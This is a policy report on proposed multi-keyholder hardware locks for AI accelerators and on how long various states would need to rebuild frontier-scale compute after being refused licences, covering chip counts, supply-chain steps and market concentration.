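# Which states could rebuild frontier AI compute without permission

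## What would a state have to rebuild, and at what scale?

Developers train advanced artificial intelligence (AI) on large clusters of accelerators, processors built for AI arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known model. Training a frontier system, one near the best of its day, takes tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators working together for months. Few firms can make accelerators, each one costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the buildings that hold them draw as much electricity as a city. Governments can therefore watch and restrict computing power ("compute") more easily than data or algorithms. Since 2022, the United States has limited which AI chips companies may sell to China.

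Export controls mostly act at the point of sale, so the seller's government has little say in what runs on a chip once the buyer has it. Several researchers have proposed building locks into chips so that they run large jobs only while an outside party keeps approving. If one government held the key, it could shut down everyone else's AI, and few other governments would accept that. Under distributed compute control, the chips would instead run large jobs only with the consent of several independent keyholders, so no government could run them alone. A government that the keyholders refuse could still try to get chips without locks. How long that would take depends on what goes into an accelerator and how many the state needs.

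### Keys and locks

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the broadest design. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors data passing between the chip and the outside world. This processor can require a licence, a signed permission with an expiry date, before the chip takes part in an activity such as a very large training run. If someone forces the enclosure open, the device erases its secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

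Petrie and colleagues leave open whether a licence needs signatures from one government in a set, a majority, or all of them. If any single signature is enough, a state that holds a key can approve its own work without the other keyholders' consent. The others can block it only if the rule requires a majority or all to sign.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how the lock itself might work. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, sit among the chip's ordinary logic, and each controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as routing data. A block powers up with a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random number and sends it out, the keyholders sign that number and return it as a licence, and the block checks the signature and raises its allowance. Every operation uses up one unit, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the logic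 it controls. Since the random number is new each time, an old licence can't be reused. The keyholders shut a chip down by withholding new licences, because an owner could shield the chip from an "off" signal. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

A refusal need not make the chip useless. Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline that no authority could withdraw, under which small clusters keep running, as do workloads that the authorities have signed as safe in advance, such as answering users' questions with an approved model. A refused government would then lose the ability to join thousands of chips for a new training run, but could still use them for much else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a harsher scheme from the research organisation RAND, in which a chip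 without a valid licence drops to 1% of its speed.

*d/acc* (vitalik-eth 2025), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, sketches a rule under which industrial AI chips would need signatures every week from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would serve every device, so the signatories could not keep one country's chips running and stop another's. The aim is a worldwide pause that cuts available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Every state would face refusal on the same day, and the question would be which could escape it first. Refusing a single state requires licences tied to particular chips, as in Petrie's design.

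None of this exists yet. Ansari sorted 20 proposed hardware mechanisms on a four-point feasibility scale and put multiparty control of training runs in the lowest class, "speculative". It has no prototype, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys, who picks the signatories, or what a chip should do when one signatory fails to answer. Off-switches and on-chip counting of operations rank one class higher, as plausible ideas that still need research and development.

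Estimates of how long the hardware would take run up to about eight years. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of the same series, estimate 1 to 4 years to get the changes into all leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older, unlocked generation stops being useful at the frontier, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. Ansari cites an earlier estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and 4 more for wide deployment. The two ranges agree, but Aarne worked on both, and Petrie and Aarne call their own design-time figure rough. Modified firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip, could bring a licence check to existing accelerators much sooner, but it would give weaker protection against anyone with a laboratory.

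Governments are close to requiring something more modest. In early December 2026, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. The act would require a location-tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Nvidia belongs to an industry group that had said such tracking might be infeasible, but the company now says it will make some overseas cloud providers use its own tracking tool. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, as reported in CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Such tracking would show where a chip is but could not switch it off, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out. Bill Foster,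 a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would propose a further step, a licence that each advanced processor must verify before it connects. Such a licence could keep a chip from connecting, but nothing in his description divides the licensing power among several states.

A treaty could also begin without any lock on the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes starting with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and developing tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms later.

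### Suppose the locks hold

From here on, we assume that the locks hold, the keyholders refuse, and the state's large clusters are locked on the day of the refusal. This rules out theft of the keys, bribery and negotiated consent, so the state can only replace the locked compute. Any unlocked chips it still owns count towards what it needs.

Assuming that the locks hold is a strong assumption. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with about a billion dollars that tries to unlock chips. A state that openly tampers with the chips in its own data centres is much harder to defend against, and Petrie treats that defence as the ambitious goal. Ansari thinks the right standard is tamper evidence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, so that a broken lock can be detected. But evidence of tampering does not stop a government that no longer cares whether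 others know. Here, "the locks hold" has to mean that forcing a chip's lock destroys the chip, and that this works across hundreds of thousands of chips controlled by a hostile state. If real locks are weaker than that, any estimate of delay based on this assumption is too long.

The assumption about the keyholders is easier to defend over a short period than a long one. Licences expire, so keyholders can refuse by doing nothing, but a six-year refusal has to last through elections, trade disputes and side deals.

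### From design to cluster

To replace its compute, a state would have to buy unlocked accelerators or make them, and hardly any country can carry out every step of making them within its borders.

A state would first have to design a processor. Engineers decide how the processor divides its work, how it moves data and which number formats it handles, and they write this down as code. They also need compilers and libraries so that AI developers can use the chip well. Nvidia already has a working product to build on, yet Petrie and Aarne cite reports that a major change of architecture takes it about three years from design to rollout.

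Specialised design software then turns the code into a physical layout of billions of transistors. It also checks that signals arrive on time and that the layout meets the rules of the factory, or fab, that will make the chip. Each fab has its own rules for each process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. The industry names nodes in nanometres, with smaller numbers meaning denser and more efficient chips. Moving a design to another fab takes months of rework, so a state that loses its foreign manufacturer also loses part of its design work.

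Lithography prints a chip's layout onto a silicon wafer, one layer at a time. A machine shines light through or off a patterned mask onto the wafer, which is coated with light-sensitive material. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older method, uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a film of water under the lens. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the newer method, uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer lines in a single exposure. A fab using DUV can get part of the way to EUV's density by splitting a layer over several exposures, but this takes longer and ruins more chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines.

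Lithography is one of many operations in the fab. Between exposures the wafer goes through etching, coating, heating and cleaning, with hundreds of steps over roughly three months. A small drift in any of them can spoil the chips. The share of chips that work is called the yield, and engineers often spend years raising it by running wafers, finding faults and making adjustments. A state with money can buy the machines quickly enough, but it can't buy the record of past mistakes that staff rely on to set them.

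An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply data fast enough. HBM consists of stacked thin memory chips, connected by vertical wires through the silicon. An H100 has five such stacks, totaling 80 gigabytes. HBM requires different fabs and a different process from logic chips, so a state that has mastered logic chips can't necessarily make HBM.

Advanced packaging connects the processor to its memory by mounting the processor and memory stacks side by side on a base with extremely dense wiring. A fault at this stage wastes a working processor and working memory. In 2023 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, said a lack of packaging capacity was causing the shortage of AI chips.

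Each finished accelerator is only one part of a supercomputer. A server typically holds eight, and switches and optical cables connect thousands of servers. Chips that train one model must exchange results constantly, so a slow network leaves them idle. Developers have found ways to train with less communication, and Ansari mentions start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are far larger, so a state should plan to build a cluster with a fast network, along with a substation and cooling system large enough to support it.

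### How many chips

The number of chips for a given training run follows from a short formula:

N = C / (p × u × t)

N is the number of chips and C is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. The denominator is the number of operations one chip performs during the run, which is its peak speed p in operations per second, times the utilisation u (the share of that peak it achieves in practice), times the run's duration t in seconds.

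A reasonable value for C is 5 × 10²⁶ operations. This is the estimate for xAI's model Grok 4 from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, and was its largest published training estimate as of September 2025. For p, Nvidia advertises the main server version of the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but that speed depends on sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in a fixed pattern and that developers seldom use in training. Without sparsity, the speed is 989 trillion, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴. A utilisation of 40% is fair for a well-run cluster, and 100 days is 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds.

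One H100 then performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.42 × 10²¹ operations over the run, so a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations needs about 146,000 chips. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts. An Nvidia server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and cooling brings this to about 1.4 kilowatts. The whole cluster therefore needs roughly 200 megawatts.

The fixed benchmark is 146,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts other chips by their speed relative to one H100. The number needed changes with the assumptions, and at 30% utilisation it rises to 195,000. If 8-bit arithmetic works for the whole run, the H100 is twice as fast and 73,000 are enough. A government that spread the run over a year would need only 40,000, but its model would then be a year behind the plan. The formula covers a single run. Developers also need compute for experiments, and more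 to serve the finished model to users, so 146,000 is closer to the minimum for entry than to what a national AI industry would need.

Making the processors for the benchmark cluster would take surprisingly few wafers. The H100's processor measures 814 square millimetres, and about 63 of them fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. If 60% work (an assumed figure), the cluster takes about 3,900 wafers. Even at a poor yield of 20% it takes 11,600, and a large modern fab starts more than that in a month. The memory requirement is larger, at about 730,000 stacks of eight chips each, or nearly six million chips. A state with a working advanced fab could therefore make the logic wafers for one cluster without much difficulty, but a state without one would have to build an industry to get a few weeks of its output. Chips made on an older process would each do less, so the cluster would need more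 of them.

The benchmark also sits far above the point where a treaty might begin to regulate. Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The formula turns their thresholds, and the estimates they cite for two well-known models, into H100s:

| Training run | Operations | H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring threshold, Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 3 |
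| Prohibition threshold, Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | about 290 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Chinese open model, 2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | about 1,200 |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI's open model, 2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | about 1,500 |
| Fixed benchmark | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 146,000 |

A state that only wanted to repeat DeepSeek-R1's training would need about 1,200 unlocked H100s, which a university consortium or a competent smuggler could obtain. Locks on large clusters won't prevent this for long. To address this, Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, an amount that would take about five years to reach their upper threshold. Petrie and colleagues accept the limit and say their mechanism can feasibly govern only frontier AI, so what a state would have to replace should be measured at the frontier.

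The largest clusters keep growing, so this report also uses a moving benchmark, which is a cluster that matches the largest one operating in the world at the time. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis first, at about 946 megawatts, between four and five times the power of the fixed benchmark. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a site that size would hold about 676,000 of them. xAI uses newer chips that do more work per watt, so the actual figure in H100-equivalents is higher.

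There seems to be no public estimate of how many operations went into training the closed frontier models of 2026, whose developers publish neither the model nor the details of its training. Nobody outside the companies can say how far these models exceed 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That fixed benchmark is best read as the scale of the 2025 frontier, and the size of Colossus 2 suggests it is already out of date.

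The fixed and moving benchmarks can give very different answers for the same country. Ansari quotes a doubling of frontier training compute about every six months. If the largest clusters grew at that pace, a state that took three years to copy today's largest cluster would end up with one sixty-fourth of the compute in the largest cluster at that time. Clusters have probably grown more slowly, because part of the increase in training compute came from longer runs. Even so, a latecomer can reach the fixed benchmark while falling further behind the moving one.

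Whether the fixed or the moving benchmark matters more depends on the government's goal. If it wants a capable model of its own, the fixed benchmark is the better guide, though it overstates the compute needed because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations each year. If it fears a rival with a stronger model, it needs to meet the moving benchmark.

### When control binds

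Control binds a state for as long as it cannot field enough unlocked chips to meet the chosen benchmark. Suppose a country has 30,000 unlocked H100-equivalents two years after a refusal and 150,000 after five. Control has bound it for five years on the fixed benchmark, but may still bind it on the moving benchmark and may never stop. Chips the state rents in someone else's data centre do not count, because the host can end the lease.

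How long the arrangement binds a state also depends on what foreign companies will sell it, and three conditions cover most of the possibilities. If foreign firms are willing sellers, perhaps because their own governments stayed out of the arrangement, the state can buy unlocked chips and the tools to make them. It then needs money, a site, electricity and a place in the sellers' order queue. If the firms refuse new sales, they still service the state's existing equipment and supply parts and materials for it, so existing fabs keep producing. In a full cut-off, those deliveries and service visits stop as well. Output will then probably fall unless the state finds substitutes, because lithography machines need spare parts and regular attention from the manufacturer's engineers, and some fab chemicals keep only for months.

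American policy towards China already covers part of this scale. The AI Overwatch Act, in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, would refuse sales to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Match Act, also in the package, covers chipmaking tools. Eastland reports that an earlier version would have barred companies such as ASML from maintaining restricted machines that Chinese fabs already own, and that the text now requires them to get US permission. A permission rule lies between refused sales and a full cut-off, and Washington could move to a full cut-off by rejecting applications, without a new law.

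Rebuilding time is counted from the day a state is refused a licence, but the state can start preparing long before then. Petrie and Aarne estimate that locked hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unlocked hardware, and anyone could inspect the design. A government that distrusted the keyholders would therefore have years of warning. It could stockpile unlocked chips while they were still on sale, or start building a fab, so that much of the wait was over by the time it was first refused a licence.

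## Which countries host AI compute, and which can make it?

Studies that rank countries by AI computing power mostly count the machines on each country's soil. That count is useful to a government that wants to regulate AI, because its inspectors can enter any building within its borders. But a state that has been refused permission needs to know who could make new machines, because the ones on its soil are locked.

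### The machines on a country's soil

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins published the first count of this kind for cloud computing in 2024, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. In October 2023 they searched the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in China. These companies divide their services into cloud regions, each a group of linked data centres near a named city, and customers choose which region to use. For each region, the researchers recorded which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent. They found only three: the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020 and the H100, then the newest.

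They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Customers could rent at least one of the chips in 101 regions in 30 countries, and nearly half of those regions were in China (27) or the United States (22). China had the most regions, but the United States had more regions with the better chips. Nine regions in China offered the A100, compared with 18 in the United States, and none in China offered the H100. Eight of the world's nine regions with H100s were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands.

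The researchers then sorted countries by their best chip. Besides the United States and China, 15 countries had A100s or H100s, which are good enough to train large models. They called this group the "Compute North". Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", had only V100s, which are better suited to running a finished model than training a new one. The remaining countries, the "Compute Desert", had none of these chips in the public cloud.

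The census records which chips a region offers but not how many, so a region with a few dozen A100s counts the same as one with tens of thousands. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten specialists to fill this gap. None would give numbers, though they generally agreed that US regions probably held more of any given chip. The census also leaves out private clusters, Google's own chips and government supercomputers, so it places Finland in the Compute Desert although the LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani has 11,912 AMD accelerators.

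The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compiles policy statistics, has adopted the method. Its paper *The geography of AI compute* lists the missing quantities as its main limitation. A newer, automated OECD version queries the cloud companies' systems directly and sorts chips into four tiers, but it also lacks quantities. Its top tier includes both the A100 and Nvidia's B300, which is five years newer, and a single top-tier chip puts a whole site in that tier.

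The Oxford researchers have since repeated their census with nine providers, three of them European. In this later edition, *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separate three questions that people often conflate: how much AI compute is located in a country, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies sell the chips inside. The list of countries gets shorter with each question.

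A fairly large number of countries host AI compute. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the new census found 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI accelerators, in 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had hardware suited to training. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China had 22, and the EU countries together had 27. The number of South American countries with AI chips fell from four in the first census to one, Brazil, but this may reflect a change in the list of chips as much as a change in the hardware installed there.

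If a domestic company must also run the data centre, the list shrinks to the United States, China and a few European countries. According to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, US companies run 87 of the AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The census leaves out smaller local providers, so it somewhat understates what other countries run for themselves. If the chips must also come from a domestic vendor, only the United States and China remain, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a graphic summary of the same research. The graphic attributes more than 95% of the world's accelerators to US chip companies.

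### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, looked more closely at operators, using different data. They searched for data centres, supercomputers and national clouds in 193 countries. They used an AI search tool to find news reports and government announcements, then checked each entry by hand. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, some built and some only planned, worth about $360 billion in total. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024.

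US companies operated 18% of these projects but accounted for 48% of total investment. Among projects described as serving AI, the US share of investment was 56%. Chinese companies operated 5% by value, and host-country companies operated 11%.

Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total. US companies run three-quarters of the rest by value. The true US share could therefore be well above 48%, or close to it if the unidentified operators are mostly local. The study also uses project value as a proxy for computing power, which is imprecise because land and labour costs vary by place. It probably misses many Chinese projects, since public information on them is scarce.

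The operator's nationality matters because governments can give orders to their own companies abroad. The US government could order an American cloud company to stop serving a customer in Frankfurt or Mumbai, even if the local government objected. Chip ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

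### Why hosting says little about rebuilding

Taiwan shows why these counts are a poor guide to who could rebuild. The first Oxford census found one AI-capable region there, with nothing better than V100s, so it placed Taiwan in the Compute South with Argentina and Peru. Yet Taiwanese fabs made the processors in nearly all the other regions. The Netherlands had the only H100 region outside the United States. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that this is perhaps because some cloud companies use the country as an infrastructure hub. The census doesn't take into account the Dutch monopoly on EUV machines, which would matter far more after a refusal.

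Hosting chips would matter much more if they had no locks. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance was in the United States and 15% in China. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute report, places the remaining tenth mostly in Europe. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. A tenth of that is 1.7 million, or nearly twelve times the fixed benchmark, so European governments that seized unlocked chips could carry out several frontier training runs at once. If the chips were locked, those governments could run only the small jobs that the keyholders allow.

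A state that hosts locked clusters keeps the buildings, substations, cooling and much of the network, and can reuse them with new chips. This could save a good deal of construction time, but only at the very end of the process, once the state has accelerators to install. It would save less if a foreign company ran the site and took its engineers and software home.

Many governments now pay for national data centres in order to depend less on foreign cloud companies. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* argues that this only shifts their dependence from one layer of American technology to another, because the chips, servers and network equipment still come largely from US companies. That is true, but those companies depend on foreign suppliers in turn. Hawkins and colleagues trace the supply chain only as far as the chip vendor, and the biggest vendor, Nvidia, owns no fabs. Working out who could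 rebuild therefore also requires identifying who carries out each step of production.

### Who can make what

The table below rates nine countries or groups of countries on eight steps. "Frontier" means that the country supplies this step for today's best accelerators. "Behind" means that it supplies only older products, small volumes or part of what the step requires. "Absent" means that it supplies nothing a maker of data-centre accelerators could use; for logic chips, this means it has no fab that can make 28-nanometre chips. Design, software, tools and materials count towards the country where the company is based, and chip production counts towards the country where the fab or packaging plant is. Brackets mark cases where these two countries differ.

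| | Design | Design software | Lithography tools | Other tools | Materials | Leading-edge logic | HBM | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Frontier | Frontier | Absent | Frontier | Behind | Frontier | Frontier (made mostly abroad) | Behind |
| China | Behind | Behind | Behind | Behind | Behind | Behind | Behind | Behind |
| Taiwan | Behind | Absent | Absent | Behind | Behind | Frontier | Frontier (US-owned) | Frontier |
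| South Korea | Behind | Absent | Absent | Behind | Behind | Frontier | Frontier | Behind |
| Japan | Behind | Absent | Behind | Frontier | Frontier | Behind | Frontier (US-owned) | Behind |
| Netherlands and Germany | Behind | Frontier (based in the US) | Frontier | Behind | Behind | Behind | Absent | Absent |
| India | Behind | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Gulf states | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
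| Russia | Behind | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The cells for the leaders in design, software, lithography, memory and packaging follow market shares compiled in July 2026 by Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. The other cells are judgements based on what each country's companies are known to make and sell, and a few are debatable. For example, Samsung's most advanced logic process has had yield problems, and a stricter judge would mark South Korea "behind" there.

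The American row has the most "frontier" cells. Nvidia, AMD and Google design the leading accelerators. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sell etching, coating and inspection tools to every advanced fab, and both Intel and TSMC run advanced fabs in Arizona. But no US company makes lithography machines for advanced chips. ASML builds the light source, an essential part of its EUV machines, in San Diego, but the United States can't make the rest of the machine. Micron, an American company, is one of only three HBM makers, but it makes most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan.

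Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are each strong in a few parts of the supply chain and weak in the rest. Taiwan can make and package processors better than anyone, but almost all of its tools and software come from abroad. South Korea is strong in memory chips. Japan makes much of what goes into a fab, including Tokyo Electron's machines, most of the world's photoresist (the light-sensitive coating on the wafer) and a large share of the wafers. Japan's Nikon still sells immersion DUV machines but never brought an EUV machine to market.

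The Netherlands and Germany share a row because EUV scanners depend on companies in both countries. ASML assembles the scanners in the Netherlands with mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German. Germany's Siemens also owns one of the three big makers of chip design software, but that business grew out of an American company and does most of its work in the United States. Neither country has a plant that makes HBM or joins it to processors.

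India gets some credit in the first column because its engineers design chips for many foreign companies, though those companies own the designs. Russian companies have designed their own processors, but relied on TSMC to make the better ones until sanctions stopped this in 2022. Russia's own fabs work at around 90 nanometres, well short of the cut-off.

The Gulf states have money and data centres but carry out no step of chip production. Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala has long been the main owner of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, whose fabs are in the United States, Germany and Singapore. If those governments sided with the keyholders, Mubadala's stake would not get Abu Dhabi any wafers.

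### How concentrated each step is

Akimitsu measures every layer of the AI supply chain with one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use when they review mergers. The calculation squares each supplier's market share and adds up the results:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one supplier's share, written as a fraction. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. US authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Because the shares are squared, the largest supplier dominates the result. A company with 90% of a market contributes 8,100, while a single rival with the remaining 10% would add only 100. Akimitsu leaves out small suppliers that the data lump together, so the published values are, if anything, slightly too low.

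For HBM the index is 4,174. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron hold the whole market, and the largest has about 57%. Shares of 57, 22 and 21% reproduce the published figure exactly. Dividing 10,000 by the index shows that the market is as concentrated as one split equally among 2.4 companies. For advanced packaging, TSMC's 90% share alone gives an index of 8,100.

Akimitsu counts companies, but several companies in one country can all answer to the same government. Two of the three HBM makers, including the largest, are South Korean, and treating them as one supplier raises the HBM index to roughly 6,600. The effect is even larger in design software, which looks like the most competitive step when counted by company. The three leading makers together hold 74% of the market and do most of their work in the United States, so the US government could probably restrict all of them at once. Akimitsu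 finds the same pattern among developers of AI models, where the index is around 500 by company and above 5,000 by country.

| Step | Leading share (Akimitsu) | Index by company (Akimitsu) | Index by country (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 | at least 5,476 |
| HBM | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 | about 6,600 |
| Accelerator design | 86% (one company) | none given | at least 7,396 |
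| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | at least 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |

Two of these figures depend heavily on how the market is defined. Akimitsu's packaging figure is for CoWoS, TSMC's name for its own process, so TSMC's share is almost bound to be very high. Intel and Samsung have their own ways of joining processors to memory. They sell far less of this packaging, but a state that could use their methods would not have to develop one from scratch. The EUV figure leaves out the slower DUV route to advanced chips, where Nikon competes with ASML. Other tools and materials are less concentrated. Five companies hold 70% of the market for fab equipment, and five hold 90% of the market for silicon wafers.

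Akimitsu gives Taiwan a 92% share of leading-edge logic, the step where a good current number would help most. A note to the table labels its figures as 2025 market data, but this one comes from a 2021 report by Khan and colleagues, so it cannot describe 2025. Since that report, TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, and Intel and Samsung have brought newer processes into production. No newer share calculated on the same basis seems to be public.

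The available estimates are vaguer and cover only AI chips. Stanford HAI reports that TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and Song and colleagues write that Taiwan manufactures nearly all advanced ones. These claims differ slightly, because a wafer TSMC makes in Arizona counts toward the company's output but not Taiwan's. The old 92% figure may still be about right for AI processors. For leading-edge logic as a whole, which includes phone and laptop processors, it is probably too high by now, though it is unclear by how much.

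### What a high index does and does not tell a refused state

A highly concentrated market can still be easy to enter. Gallium, a metal used mostly in optical and power components, is the most concentrated of the minerals Akimitsu covers. China produces 99% of the world's primary supply, which gives gallium a concentration index of 9,804, and in 2024 it banned exports to the United States. But aluminium ore contains traces of gallium, and refineries outside China process about a third of the world's alumina while recovering almost none of the gallium in it. To recover it, they would need to add a recovery circuit to their existing plants. According to an assessment that Akimitsu cites, existing bauxite and zinc streams could yield five times as much gallium as is currently produced.

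HBM's index is less than half of gallium's, but HBM is much harder to replace because a newcomer would need years to reach a good yield. A state trying to rebuild can therefore use the index to judge how few governments it takes to block a step, but the index is a poor guide to how long it would take to replace the blocked supplier.

Akimitsu also explains why paying more doesn't get around a refusal to sell. If an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ%. If a material accounts for 0.1% of an accelerator's cost, a tenfold increase in its price makes the accelerator only 0.9% more expensive, which any government would pay. But if nobody will sell the material, production stops, however cheap the material used to be.

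### Does any state hold the whole chain?

Reports on AI sovereignty commonly claim that no country is self-sufficient. Song and colleagues write this about AI as a whole, including data, talent and energy. Brookings (2026) also finds choke points at every layer, and recommends "managed interdependence", meaning alliances and a wider choice of suppliers, over trying to do everything at home. Both are advising governments on spending. The claim is precise enough for that purpose, but it needs to be more exact for a state that others refuse to supply, because a chip supply chain with one missing step produces no accelerators.

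At the frontier, the claim is true of every country in the table. The United States comes closest to self-sufficiency but lacks lithography machines. Even the Netherlands, whose one great strength is lithography, could not build an EUV machine without German mirrors and an American light source.

China is the only country in the table with companies working at every step, though it isn't rated "frontier" at any of them. Chinese companies design accelerators, write chip design software, build fab tools, make logic and memory chips, and package them.

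China's position is weaker than the row suggests, because it has a company at each step but does not run the whole chain on domestic products. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, prints its best chips with immersion DUV machines from ASML. Chinese lithography machines exist, but they have not replaced ASML's for this work in volume. Song and colleagues judge that China still lacks the scale and technological maturity of supply chains aligned with the United States.

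Memory is China's other weakness. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory, that figure could drop to about 1% by 2028. Part of the decline would come from Nvidia's growth, but the estimate still treats foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as necessary for Huawei.

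One weak step can hold back all the others. If a state can make L working processors in a year, M stacks of HBM, and package P accelerators, and each accelerator needs five stacks as the H100 does, then its output is

N = min(L, M/5, P)

A state with 150,000 processors and packaging for all of them, but only 300,000 memory stacks, would finish 60,000 accelerators. The other 90,000 processors would sit in storage until the state obtained more memory, so averaging a country's marks across the row would be misleading.

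A few percent of Nvidia's output is still a lot of chips. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year, which means that roughly 12 million of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents arrived in the latest year. Nvidia accounts for a little over 60% of the total. If its share of the new chips was similar, it added about 7 million. Four percent of that is around 290,000, or twice the fixed benchmark. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since Epoch AI's 4% is a ceiling and applies to 2026, when Nvidia is producing more. But it suggests that a supply chain well behind the frontier can still matter, at least for a state that only wants to reach the fixed benchmark.

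Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* goes further than most in stating that only the United States and China can currently afford full-stack autonomy. They may well have the money and the markets to build every step, but neither has done so yet.

Many states that are refused permission would also not need full self-sufficiency, because only a full cut-off would force a state to perform all eight steps itself. If sellers were willing, the Gulf states could buy finished accelerators without performing any of the steps. If sellers refused, a state's installed tools would matter more than its ability to make them. Taiwan is marked "absent" under lithography, but TSMC's fabs there hold a large share of the world's EUV machines and would keep running.

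## Could a state make do with older chips?

Many more states could get older chips than new ones. *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023) puts the cost of a new 5 nm fab at about $10 billion and a new 180 nm fab at about $100 million. A state could also collect used accelerators that predate the locks. Either way, it would need more chips and more electricity for the same training run.

### The benchmark on older accelerators

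The table below applies the formula behind the fixed benchmark to the published speeds of older Nvidia chips, keeping utilisation at 40% and the run at 100 days.

| Chip | Node | Trillion operations per second | Watts | Chips needed | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 4 nm | 989 | 700 | 146,000 | 100 MW |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 312 | 400 | 464,000 | 190 MW |
| V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 125 | 300 | 1.16 million | 350 MW |
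| M40 (2015) | 28 nm | about 7 | 250 | 21 million | 5.2 GW |

The A100 figures come from Nvidia's data sheet, and Fudzilla's *Nvidia unveils the A100 Tensor Core GPU* gives the same speed for the V100. The M40 gains nothing from 16-bit arithmetic, so its figure is for 32-bit. Servers and cooling roughly double the power an H100 cluster draws. At the same ratio, the A100 site would need about 370 MW, the V100 site 700 MW and the M40 site 10 GW. The V100 site would still need less power than Colossus 2, but the M40 site would need more than Switzerland's average electricity use.

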